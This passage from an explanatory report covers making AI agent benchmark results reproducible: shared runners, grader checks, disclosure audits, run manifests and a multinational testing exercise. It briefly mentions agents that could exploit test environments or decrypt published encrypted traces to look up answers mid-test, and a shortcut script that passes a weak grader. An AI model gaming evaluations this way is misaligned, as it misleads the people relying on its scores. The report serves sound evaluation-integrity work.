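| A label for who took each action | Liu | The grader's actions in the agent's records |
| Grader version, with a list of verdicts changed by regrading | Liu | The 77 changed verdicts on the airline tasks |
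| A limit on failed calls during regrading | Liu | The telecom bug, before the program printed a score |

Liu also recommends including a machine-readable list of known errors in each archive. HAL's notes are on its website, so they won't reach someone who downloaded the traces in August.

If a team can add only one of these, the share of rollouts graded is probably the best choice. It is a single number, and readers who saw "30% accuracy, 51% graded" would have had reason not to compare the Generalist with Tool-Calling. None of the checks would have found the faulty airline tasks, because the grader ran on those as intended but compared the agents' work with the wrong answer.

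## Python tools and guides for sharing an evaluation

A team that builds its own evaluation runner has to write all of these checks, as well as the code that starts containers, calls models and saves traces. The company Quesma built its own runner for CompileBench, its benchmark of whether agents can compile open-source projects. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* describes the result as a mix of Go, Rust, Python and shell scripts that became a burden to maintain. Quesma then moved the benchmark to Harbor, an open-source runner from the Laude Institute, which also created Terminal-Bench.

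### What a shared runner does

Much of a runner's code, from starting each environment to saving the grade, can be the same for every benchmark.

If two teams use the same version of a runner, they can rule out most of this code as the reason their scores differ. Sharing a runner also saves time. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL had a shared runner, and running one serially could take weeks. HAL's runner spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours. A team benefits even if nobody reruns its evaluation, because running a fixed set of tasks also lets it track response times, token use, costs and error rates, as Anthropic points out.

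A fault in a shared runner, such as HAL's missing grades or doubled costs, can affect the results of everyone who uses it.

Many shared runners define tasks, tools and graders as Python objects. A team distributes these as a package, which others run with one command and a stored configuration.

### An evaluation as a Python package

This invented pseudocode sets up a simple version of the refund task from the failure taxonomies. Real runners differ in their syntax.

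```python
TEMPLATE = """You work for an online shop.
Customer {customer} wants a refund for their latest order.
You have {max_steps} steps."""

@tool
def list_orders(customer):
    """List a customer's orders, oldest first."""  # the model reads this
    return shop.orders(customer)

def latest_order_refunded(shop, case):             # the grader
    return shop.refunds() == [case.latest_order]   # checks the database

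@evaluation(version="1.2.0")
def refunds(max_steps=20, agent=simple_loop):
    return Evaluation(
        cases=load("customers.json"),              # 100 customers
        template=TEMPLATE,
        tools=[list_orders, refund_order],
        environment="shop@sha256:9f2c...",         # a digest, not a tag
        agent=agent,                               # the scaffold
        grader=latest_order_refunded,
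        on_crash="record",                         # keep crashed rollouts
    )
```

One command runs it:

```
run-eval refunds --model example-model-2026-11-01 --attempts 5
```

The log might begin like this:

```
evaluation  refunds 1.2.0, commit a41b07e
settings    max_steps=20, agent=simple_loop, attempts=5
model       example-model-2026-11-01
rollouts    500 started, 492 graded, 8 crashed
passed      310
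traces      logs/refunds/0001.json to 0500.json
```

A reader of this log can calculate a score of 62.0% if crashes count as failures and 63.0% if they don't. A second team can install the package and repeat the run, or change only the `agent` argument to test another scaffold on the same tasks with the same grader.

Writing an evaluation as code also makes it easy to change by accident. The sentence in quotation marks under `list_orders` is a docstring, a note normally meant for other programmers. Many agent frameworks turn it into the tool description that the model reads, so a programmer who tidies up the documentation may be editing the prompt. Huang's experiments with tool descriptions showed how much one missing sentence can worsen the results. Defaults carry a similar risk. If version 1.3.0 of the package raised `max_steps` to 50, the same command would run a different evaluation.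 The log therefore has to record the values the runner used as well as the options the user typed.

### Inspect AI, Harbor and HAL's runner

Inspect AI, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is structured much like the pseudocode. An evaluation in Inspect is a Python function that combines a dataset, a solver (the scaffold) and a scorer (the grader). The agent's tools can run inside a container. A companion package, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of many public benchmarks, which a team can run by name. Each run writes a log of the settings and package versions, along with every rollout's messages, tool calls, errors and grades.

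In Harbor, a rollout is called a trial and a collection of trials is a job. A job can combine several datasets, agents and models. One file, `job.yaml`, holds its configuration, and the command `harbor run` starts it. Harbor is a Python program, but people can write tasks for it using only text files and shell scripts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes adapters that bring more than 80 existing benchmarks into Harbor and let any agent attempt them. One dataset based on this work has task-by-task scores from 29 benchmarks for nine models and four scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also analysed this dataset.

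HAL's runner accepts any scaffold with a Python function called `run` that takes the input and returns a dictionary of responses. HAL's team used it for 21,730 rollouts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or just under $2 per rollout. Earlier research had compared four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. With the common interface, a single scaffold could run on eight of the benchmarks. HAL's team has since archived the runner's repository, so a new project is better off with Inspect or Harbor.

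| | Inspect AI | Harbor | HAL's runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a task | Python function | Folder of text files and scripts | Task data and grading code behind a common interface |
| Prompts | In the source code, with the messages as sent in the log | Task text in `instruction.md`, the rest in the scaffold's code | In the scaffold's code, with the text as sent in the log of model calls |
| Versions | Package versions in the log | Settings in the job configuration | The benchmark's frozen software in an environment of its own |
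| Errors | With each rollout in the log | With each trial | In the run's logs, though a missing grade became a zero |
| Traces | In the same log | `agent/trajectory.json` | In Weave, a logging service |

The model name that a runner records doesn't always identify the exact model that answered. Providers can update a model without announcing it, and HAL's team found that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to several providers, could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

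The software between the runner and the model also changes. HAL uses LiteLLM, a library that lets the same code call models from many providers. When GPT-5 came out, LiteLLM did not yet support its reasoning settings, and HAL's team had to fix this and other bugs. Several scaffolds also broke when OpenAI removed an interface argument that they used with o3 and o4-mini. Such causes would be missing from a log that includes the model and the scaffold but not the version of the library between them.

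*harbor-hf*, an add-on that runs Harbor jobs on Hugging Face's servers, is much stricter about versions. Its configuration must list exact commits for the code, models and benchmarks, and hashes for the container images and tasks. If anything is missing, the program rejects the run before it starts. This works well for open-weight models, whose files have a commit, but closed models have no commit to list.

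A runner's records also limit what others can study later. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacks the detailed costs per run that HAL publishes. HAL's costs needed correcting, which Liu could do only because HAL had published its logs.

For most new evaluations, the choice between Inspect and Harbor depends on the tasks. Inspect suits tasks that need a lot of custom logic around the model, such as a simulated customer with its own prompt. Harbor suits tasks that run entirely in a container, especially if the agents are finished command-line products.

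### The Raman-spectrum example

A runner does not check whether a team's task and grader are good. Hugging Face published a guide to this part of the work on 23 November 2026, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026). The guide advises teams to start from existing tasks and tools and to put their own effort into domain knowledge and validation.

Their example is a physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra of graphene. A Raman spectrum shows how a material changes the wavelength of laser light, and graphene produces a few characteristic peaks. Researchers fit a curve to each peak, and the ratio between two of the peaks indicates how many defects the sample has. Ghosh and colleagues took a public task of this kind from Terminal-Bench and rebuilt it in eight steps. A Korean summary of the guide, Park's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트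 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), lists where each part of the new evaluation is:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Task instructions | `instruction.md` |
| Environment | A container on Hugging Face's servers |
| Scaffold | Terminus-2 |
| Runner | Harbor, with three rollouts per task |
| Trace | `agent/trajectory.json` |
| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` |
| Grader | `tests/test.sh` |

The parts are separate files, so another team can inspect or reuse one without the rest. Running the reference solution in place of an agent shows whether the task can be solved.

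The guide's advice is to test the evaluation before running any models on it. Ghosh and colleagues used a script that reads off the height of each peak instead of fitting a curve. The script produced the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, even though it had skipped the work that the laboratory wanted to test. Ghosh and colleagues therefore made the grader check the fitted values for each peak as well.

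The eight spectra were synthetic, which may have helped the script. In real measurements with overlapping peaks or a sloping background, a peak's height can differ from the fitted value. A laboratory that used the weak grader to choose an agent might not notice the problem until it worked with such measurements.

The traces were needed to interpret the results of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With three rollouts on each of eight tasks, it passed 11 of 24 (46%). Of the 13 failed rollouts, 11 produced no result file and two contained a wrong fit. When the model did deliver a file, it was correct in 11 of 13 cases (85%). A laboratory that saw only the 46% might conclude that the model is bad at fitting peaks and look for another one, whereas reading the traces would lead it to first find out why the model so often delivered no file.

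The 46% is still the right headline score, because a missing file is useless to the laboratory. But it is a rough estimate: with 24 rollouts, the standard error can be as large as 10 points, even if the score is meant to describe only these eight spectra. Ghosh and colleagues compared six models this way and published the tasks and run records. However, they describe the tasks as a development set, and a small difference between two of the models would be weak evidence that one is better.

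### What to open and what to protect

Publishing every part of an evaluation makes it easy to check but also lets the test tasks get into training data, so many evaluators keep their tasks private. Drawing on the guide, Park reports that 60% of the Intelligence Index v5, a combined score from the company Artificial Analysis, comes from private test sets or evaluations with withheld answers. Google DeepMind has gone further by piloting double-blind evaluation, in which a secure computing environment hides the test prompts from the model's owner and the model's weights from the evaluator.

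Ghosh and colleagues object that secrecy doesn't guarantee quality and prevents outsiders from looking for faults. They cite a finding that only one source has reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Their guide includes a table of what to open and what to protect in the tasks, environment, grader, traces and results, and a six-point checklist to use before publication. Its general rule is that a team may protect the test items but should publish the runner and scaffold, the grading method and the reasons for the task design.

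A test script often contains the expected answers, so a team that wants to publish its grading code but keep the answers private has to put them in separate files from the start. If the team also publishes a few tasks with complete traces, outsiders can run the grader on them and look for shortcuts. They would still need the team's help to reproduce the score on the hidden tasks.

Shared infrastructure can make that help easier to give. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes running six open models on a private Google benchmark, *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam*, entirely on Hugging Face's servers. According to Rogge, such a run usually takes a workstation, several access keys and a laptop left running for a day. Grading may also need a second container and a model as judge. The code for the run is public but the benchmark is private, so outsiders can check how the scores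 were produced but cannot see the tasks.

### Advice from a benchmark builder

Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, published ten days after the guide, takes four positions on what makes a good agent benchmark:

- The tasks should have real business or industrial value.
- Experts in the field should write or specify them.
- Their difficulty should be at the edge of what current models can do.
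- The results should help to diagnose failures as well as produce an average.

Both publications recommend testing a grader on submissions whose correct grade is known, which Steunebrink calls control submissions. In the Raman example, the controls are the reference solution, which must pass, and the shortcut script, which must fail. Both publications also recommend diagnosis, and the 11 missing files are a good reason for it.

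They disagree more about where a team should begin. Ghosh and colleagues recommend adapting a public task, which is quick and provides a working environment. But the task may already be in the training data, be too easy for the best models, or have little practical value. Following Steunebrink's standards avoids these problems but requires experts and a new environment. An adapted task is probably enough for a laboratory choosing an agent for its own work, but a benchmark meant to rank frontier models for several years needs to follow Steunebrink's standards.

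Steunebrink also gives more attention to environments that change as the agent acts in them. This includes whether the tools work properly, whether rollouts are isolated from each other, how far to freeze the environment in time and how to secure it against agents that exploit it. These questions hardly arise in the Raman task, because the agent reads one file and writes another. In a simulated shop or airline, such problems can affect the score, as WebArena's posting limit did.

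For graders that use a list of criteria, Steunebrink proposes describing what each criterion examines, how it is verified, how it counts towards the score and where it came from. For example, the check on a fitted peak uses code to examine the result file and decides whether the rollout passes. It was added because of the attempt with the shortcut script. A second team could then tell which criteria depend on a judge model and so might give different results when the judge changes.

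Of all this advice, including control submissions helps reproduction most, because a task's value and difficulty don't affect whether two teams get the same score. If a release includes a solution that must pass and a shortcut that must fail, a second team can run both before it pays for any model calls. An unexpected grade means something is wrong with the team's copy of the environment or the grader.

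### Why importing a grader beats rewriting it

Graders can look easy to rewrite. SWE-bench's rule for a successful fix fits into a sentence. But code that applies the rule has to find out what happened when the tests ran. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, built 32,079 tasks of this kind from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages, and they had to deal with several ways in which a grader can go wrong:

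- **Misread output.** In some languages, including Scala, the names and order of the tests in the printed output can vary between runs. Code that relies on this text may assign a result to the wrong test. The researchers used structured report files where they could.
- **Old programs.** In C and C++, a patch changes the source code but not the program that the computer has already built from it. A grader that doesn't rebuild the program tests the old version, so a correct patch fails.
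- **Unstable tests.** Some tests pass in one run and fail in the next with the same code. The researchers ran each task three times and kept only those with the same outcomes every time.

SWE-bench's tasks are in Python, so rebuilding is less of a problem there, but a new grader still has to interpret the test output of 12 projects. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a scoring bug in its own SWE-bench Lite experiment. The experiment had 1,650 runs, in which an agent revised its fixes to 55 issues over several rounds.

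A bug in a rewritten grader is hard to notice because the results can look reasonable. Suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct patches at random. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks scores 54%, and one that solves 50% scores 45%. The ranking is still correct and neither score is surprising, but another team using the official grader would get different scores and might blame the scaffold. If the wrong rejections are concentrated in one project, they can also change the ranking.

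The team can find the fault by grading patches that are known to be correct. Each SWE-bench task comes with the fix that the project's developers wrote, and testing these fixes requires no model calls. If 50 randomly chosen fixes all pass, the grader very probably rejects fewer than 6% of correct patches, because a grader that rejected 6% would pass all 50 only about 5% of the time. Testing all the fixes is better still. The team should also submit an empty patch for each task, because a grader that passes everything would also pass all the correct fixes.

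Importing the official grader avoids most of this work and takes one line if the grader is in a Python package, but a team also imports the grader's mistakes, such as the telecom bug in τ²-bench. A reproduction needs the official grader, and running a second, independent grader on the same stored rollouts can help reveal those mistakes. When the two verdicts differ, someone should read the trace. A team with time for only one grader should import the official one and run the known-correct fixes through it.

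### Agents and tasks in other languages

Python is a practical choice for a shared runner because most researchers who evaluate models already use it, and so do the main libraries for calling models. But the runner, the agent and the task can each be written in a different language.

An agent that isn't written in Python needs an adapter. With HAL's interface, this would be a short `run` function that starts the agent as a separate program, gives it the task and returns its answer. The adapter also has to pass on the time limit, errors and token counts, and anything it leaves out will be missing from the record. Adapting an agent may also change it. HAL's team modified scaffolds so that they would not fail silently. This made the scores fairer, but the agents tested were not exactly those their developers had released. A team that modifies an agent should publish its changes.

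Some developers prefer an evaluation library in their own language, so that they can use tools they know. Foojay's *Evaluating Java AI Agents with Harness Evals* (2026) presents one for agents written in Java. Developers who rewrite a Python benchmark for it also have to rewrite the grader or find a way to call the original, and they run into the problems described above.

The programming language of the task matters more, because it can change what the evaluation measures. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replicate published findings from the social and behavioural sciences with new data. It includes 39 studies that people have already tried to replicate, 20 of them successfully. Many analyses in these fields use languages other than Python, such as R. The researchers compared agents that ran the existing code in its original language with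 agents that first translated it into Python.

Translation led to fewer crashes because the agent had less software to install. But it could also lose information, so that the Python version ran without an error but gave a wrong result. For example, statistical functions in two languages may handle missing values differently. In ReplicatorBench, a replication succeeds only if the new data show a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original study, so a small numerical difference can change whether it succeeds.

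A Python-only version of such a benchmark would therefore look more reliable than it is, because a wrong number is harder to notice than a crash, which appears in the log. The benchmark would also test a skill that the original task did not require, since an agent might understand the analysis but translate it badly into Python. If a team has to use one language for practical reasons, it should check a sample of the translated analyses against the output of the original code.

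*SWE-rebench V2* shows that a benchmark can keep its tasks in their own languages without a separate system for each. All 20 languages go through the same steps, and only the base image, the test command and the code that reads the results differ. A single language may need several images. For example, the researchers prepared separate images for Java 11, 17 and 21 because old projects may not build with a new version. They installed each project's software in advance so that the tests do not depend on downloads.

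Scores are hard to compare between programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues cite earlier multilingual benchmarks as evidence that the choice of language changes both the difficulty of tasks and the behaviour of agents. Their rules for choosing projects also vary by language. Projects in widely used languages such as Python, Java and Go needed at least 25 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub) and 15 closed issues, while those in rarer languages needed only 10 stars and one closed issue, because stricter limits would have left too few projects. If an agent does worse in a rare language, the reason may be the language itself, or that the projects are smaller and their issues less clearly written. A single average over all the languages would hide this and depend heavily on how many tasks each one contributes, so a team should publish the score and the number of tasks for each language.

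## Adoption by other teams and what prevents it

Before a team can run someone else's evaluation, it has to find out what the original team ran. Shared runners record most of this automatically, but the papers that introduced the best-known agent benchmarks often leave it out.

### What benchmark papers disclose

After failing to reconcile two SWE-bench scores, Moghadasi and Ghaderi went through twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public repositories to see how much each one discloses. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks. The other four introduced static benchmarks, where a model answers once without tools. A single auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields:

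- **Benchmark identity:** the benchmark's version, the tasks included and the grader's version.
- **Scaffold:** its name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and container digest.
- **Inference settings:** the model, the software that served it, the sampling settings, the attempts per task and the date.
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time or money.
- **Failures:** named categories, a count for each, and the tasks they belong to.

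A paper's total is the average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Mean of eight agent papers | Mean of four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All fields | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reports the cost of inference or a container digest. AgentBench has the highest total score of the eight (0.70), partly because it counts its failures by category. Every score of zero came from an omission rather than a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore expect software that records the details automatically to help more than stricter peer review.

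The scores don't support the explanation that part of the gap between agent and static papers comes from the scaffold field, which only agent papers have to fill in. Agent papers average 0.44 on that field, which is above their overall mean, and without it the mean would fall to 0.36. The cost field contributes more to the gap, but its scoring was inconsistent. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got zero for reporting the same kind of figure. If MBPP had also got zero, the mean for static papers would be 0.59.

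A gap would probably remain if someone else did the scoring. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores, and changing three of them by half a point would move the agent mean by less than 0.04.

For OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and for MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the repository because a conversion tool had failed on the full text, so some details marked as missing may be in the papers. The choice of papers limits the audit more. All twelve introduce benchmarks, and several are older than most scaffolds. The original SWE-bench paper scored zero on the scaffold field because it tested models without one. The results are therefore weak evidence of how teams report agent scores today.

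### A manifest for every run

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a run manifest, a small file that the evaluation software writes at the end of each run. This abridged example uses their main headings and invented values for the refund evaluation from the section on Python tools:

```json
{
  "identity":  {"benchmark": "refunds", "version": "1.2.0",
                "commit": "a41b07e", "cardinality": 100},
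  "harness":   {"scaffold": "simple_loop", "max_steps": 20,
                "tools": ["list_orders", "refund_order"],
                "container_digest": "sha256:9f2c..."},
  "inference": {"model_alias": "example-model-2026-11-01",
                "temperature": 0.7, "passes_per_task": 5,
                "run_date": "2026-11-20"},
  "cost":      {"input_tokens": 41200000, "output_tokens": 1900000,
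                "dollar_cost_usd": 152.10},
  "failures":  {"env_error": 8, "loop": 61,
                "tool_error": 47, "wrong_state": 74},
  "headline_metric": {"name": "refunded", "value": 0.62}
}
```

The manifest shows that the 190 failures include 8 environment errors and that a rerun would cost about $150. For two open-source tools, SWE-agent and BrowserGym, the code that writes a manifest takes about 30 lines. Once that code is in place, producing each manifest takes almost no work. Manifests also help the team that produced them, for example when someone has to reconstruct last month's settings. Leaderboard maintainers could ask for a manifest with every submission and show which fields are complete, without running any model.

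The script that checks manifests catches missing fields and wrong types, but it would accept a temperature of 999. The full template identifies the system prompt only by a hash, so a second team can confirm that it has the right text but can't recover that text from the manifest. The prompts, code and traces still have to be released separately.

### Google's benchmark on Hugging Face's servers

Running another team's evaluation takes work even with full disclosure. For example, Rogge recently ran six open models on Google's private engineering benchmark. Each task is a container holding a whole project, sometimes with several running applications, and the agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

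Rogge used scaffolds not built for this benchmark, and parts of the setup broke even though Hugging Face's platform supports the benchmark directly. A team with its own servers and no contact with the benchmark's owner would probably find the setup harder.

The run shows that outsiders can use a private benchmark if its owner cooperates. It does not test earlier scores, because changing a model's scaffold makes it a different agent.

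### The joint testing exercise of 2025

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger case from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025, participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested agents together, more to learn about methods than to score particular models.

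One half of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office, the UK and Australia ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They used two benchmarks that other teams had built, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). In each task, an agent has to find a hidden string, for instance by breaking a code.

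The three members first ran a common baseline, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then varied different settings on two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two alternative prompts | No significant effect on success |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens |
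| Limit of 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Higher temperature | A lower success rate for one of the two models |

The result for tools is weaker than it looks because Python and the command line were still installed in the container, so an agent without the Python tool could start Python from the command line. This workaround increased token use, which on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F when the Python tool was missing.

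The report is inconsistent about which model did worse at a higher temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E's average score on InterCode was 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. But the report's list of key findings names Model F, as does the web summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Based on the detailed figures, Model E is probably correct. Other teams can't check this by rerunning the models because the report doesn't identify them, even though anyone can download the weights.

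Faulty environments were a serious problem. A keyword search for signs such as missing files and timeouts flagged 13% of Model E's failed attempts on InterCode and 40% of Model F's. In a task that both models failed all ten times, an agent tried to download a file but its container couldn't find the website, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task referred to a file as `encrypt.txt` when its name was `encrypt.py`. According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

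The two percentages don't measure the share of failures caused by faulty environments, because an agent may see an error message and then fail for another reason, and a keyword search misses some faults. A separate search by a language model found internet problems in almost all of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or agents may have tried the internet only once they were stuck.

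The other half of the exercise tested whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but the participants had to change many of them:

- They turned questions written for chatbots into instructions for agents and wrote tools to go with them.
- Some benchmarks used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same call could return different results. The participants replaced these tools with ordinary code.
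- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail.
- A simulated GitHub search did not accept the syntax of the real one, which agents kept using.

The grading prompt also needed revision. Its first version listed only ways to fail, which led the judge models to flag some successful rollouts as failures. With the final prompt, the judges still disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another about the same rollout.

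These teams had government support, common software and direct contact with each other, but still had to redesign tasks, tools and grading instructions. Seah and colleagues break the cybersecurity results down by model, benchmark and setting but not by institute, so the exercise doesn't measure how closely three teams agree when they run the same evaluation.

### The cost of a rerun

A team that wants to check a published score often can't tell what a rerun would cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which is enough to determine whether many teams can afford a rerun. For the same model, pass rates in different scaffolds were at most 8 points apart, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. With only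 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed smaller real differences.

Cost also leads teams to run only some of a benchmark's tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider this reasonable as long as the team reports which tasks it ran.

The easiest check is to recompute the score from stored traces, as Liu did for two leaderboards in a few days. If there is reason to doubt the traces, a second team can rerun a random sample of tasks.

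Suppose the original team ran 500 tasks five times each and published the result for every task. A second team reruns 100 of them once and compares its score with the original score on the same 100 tasks. For the mixture of easy, hard and uncertain tasks used in the section on chance, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.083. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.083}{100} + \frac{0.083}{500}} \approx 0.032,$$

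or 3.2 points. Chance alone keeps the difference within about 6 points in 95% of cases. The second team would therefore detect a ten-point error almost nine times in ten, with 100 rollouts instead of 2,500. It would usually miss an error of two or three points, but the gaps that make people doubt a score are often larger than that.

### Containers, models and scaffolds that others cannot get

The MLE-bench repository includes the command for building its container, but the resulting image's digest varies between builds, so two teams that follow the instructions may end up with different software. Publishing the finished image along with its digest would solve this. Rented servers, like those Rogge used, spare a team from setting up its own machines, but the team then depends on the company that runs them.

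**Commercial models.** Recording the run date helps only if the provider publishes a list of changes to compare it with, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that outsiders can't force a provider to publish one. Including an open-weight model in every evaluation would partly solve this. If a second team matches the original score with the open model but not with the commercial one, its setup is probably sound and the commercial model has probably changed. This works only if the report names the open model, which the joint testing exercise did not do.

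If a company keeps its scaffold secret, a second team can use the product while the same version is available or substitute an open scaffold. Golev's results suggest that substituting a scaffold may change how an agent fails even if its score stays similar. Each of the three scaffolds had typical failures that appeared with both models. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK often reached its turn limit. Two models are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. A company can make its result easier to check by publishing the requests its scaffold sends to the model and a score for the same model in an open scaffold.

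### Private data in traces

Traces can contain passwords and personal information, and automatic filters miss some of it. *harbor-hf* therefore redacts and checks the complete records and stores them privately before a run can publish anything. The public website shows only cleaned tables and basic information about the files.

This protects private data better than publishing filtered traces, and each published figure can still be traced to a stored record. But outsiders can't see the records, so they can't check them for mistakes such as HAL's missing grades. A team with sensitive data could still publish complete traces for tasks that involve no real people.

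### When a project ends

HAL's maintainers archived its repository in July 2026. Liu's later report led only to notes beside the old scores. Liu argues that this usually happens after a project closes, because nobody recalculates the old results.

Rebuilding an archived evaluation can also introduce differences. HAL installs a modified copy of τ-bench. On three of the 50 airline tasks, the copy's reference answers differ from those in the version named in HAL's setup. A team that used the named version could grade those tasks differently without knowing it. Liu graded the rollouts with both sets of answers and found that the pooled results did not change, but another agent's results might.

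A team that expects its funding to end can prepare a final release with the container images, an exact copy of every dependency, and a file of known errors stored with the data. An open licence lets others continue the work. If they change the tasks or the grader, they should change the benchmark's name or version number and report old and new scores separately. τ²-bench, for example, shows results for versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs.

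### Credit for checking

Most model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. A common complaint is that researchers get little credit for repeating somebody else's evaluation, and this could be the reason. But teams may also lack money or access, or may check a result privately and publish nothing when it holds up.

Badges such as ACM's give some recognition, though usually to the original authors. A leaderboard could also credit those who check a result by listing their score as a separate entry under their names. Public institutes have another reason to check results, since testing models is part of their job. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026), for example, describes a joint effort by the UK institute and the EvalEval Coalition.

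### Open tasks or secure tests

Published tasks may end up in a model's training data, or an agent may look up the answers during a test. InterCode's tasks come from picoCTF, a public hacking competition whose participants post their solutions online. Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from finding these solutions during a test, but it also breaks any task that requires a download. A team can avoid this by putting the necessary files in the container beforehand.

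Secret tasks avoid these leaks but are harder for outsiders to check. Evaluators have tried several compromises:

| Method | What it helps prevent | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a public key | Automatic collection of tasks for training | Everything | Anyone who wants the answers can decrypt them |
| Held-out tasks | Training on the tasks or looking them up | The code, the grader and any sample tasks | Only the owner can rerun the full test |
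| Gated access | Anonymous copying | Everything, if the owner approves them | The owner may turn critics away, and approved users may leak tasks |
| Runs by a third party | Developers tuning their agents to the tasks | The third party's report | Outsiders have to trust the third party |

HAL's encrypted traces are an example of the first method. Liu opened well over a hundred of the 380 archives with the passphrase from HAL's published script, and the audit depended on opening them. An agent with internet access could open them the same way during a test.

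Held-out tasks can show whether public ones have leaked. Suppose a team divides 500 tasks at random, publishes 250 and keeps the rest secret. A model that has seen the public tasks should score higher on them. But scores on the two halves will also differ by chance, because one half may be harder. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the standard deviation of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than 9 points is weak evidence of a leak. The team can improve the test by also running a model trained before the tasks were published, to see which half is harder.

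Even when evaluators use gated access or a third party, the tasks they send to a commercial model pass through the provider's servers. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot addresses this, but few evaluators have such a system.

For a benchmark meant to last several years, it is probably best for the owner to publish the code, the grader and a random sample of tasks with complete traces, and to have an independent organisation run the hidden tasks. Publishing the result for each hidden task under a code number would let others calculate margins of error and compare agents task by task. When the owner retires the benchmark, they can release the hidden tasks so that others can check the old scores.

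### What the law requires and what officials advise

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It doesn't require providers to publish their evaluation code or traces.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to making their evaluations reproducible. The Code accepts evidence such as reproductions by independent parties and the secure release of evaluation data, code and environments to the AI Office. Signatories also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these may be whole trajectories.

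Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If half the rollouts have a visible fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will show it, but the chance falls to 41% if 10% of rollouts have it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but this doesn't help a university group that wants to rerun the evaluation, because the material goes to the regulator.

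In the United States, NIST's *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft in January 2026, is purely advisory. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

The recommendations from the joint testing exercise are also advice. UK AISI lists three:

- Try different settings on a few representative tasks to find the best ones for each model.
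- Set the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping.
- Make sure that agents have everything they need to complete every task, and consider excluding tasks that repeatedly fail because of the environment.

Tuning the settings for each model makes a score harder to reproduce unless the team publishes the final settings. Excluding tasks after seeing the results is riskier, because a team could drop the tasks its preferred model failed. Running known solutions before the evaluation would find many broken tasks without that risk.
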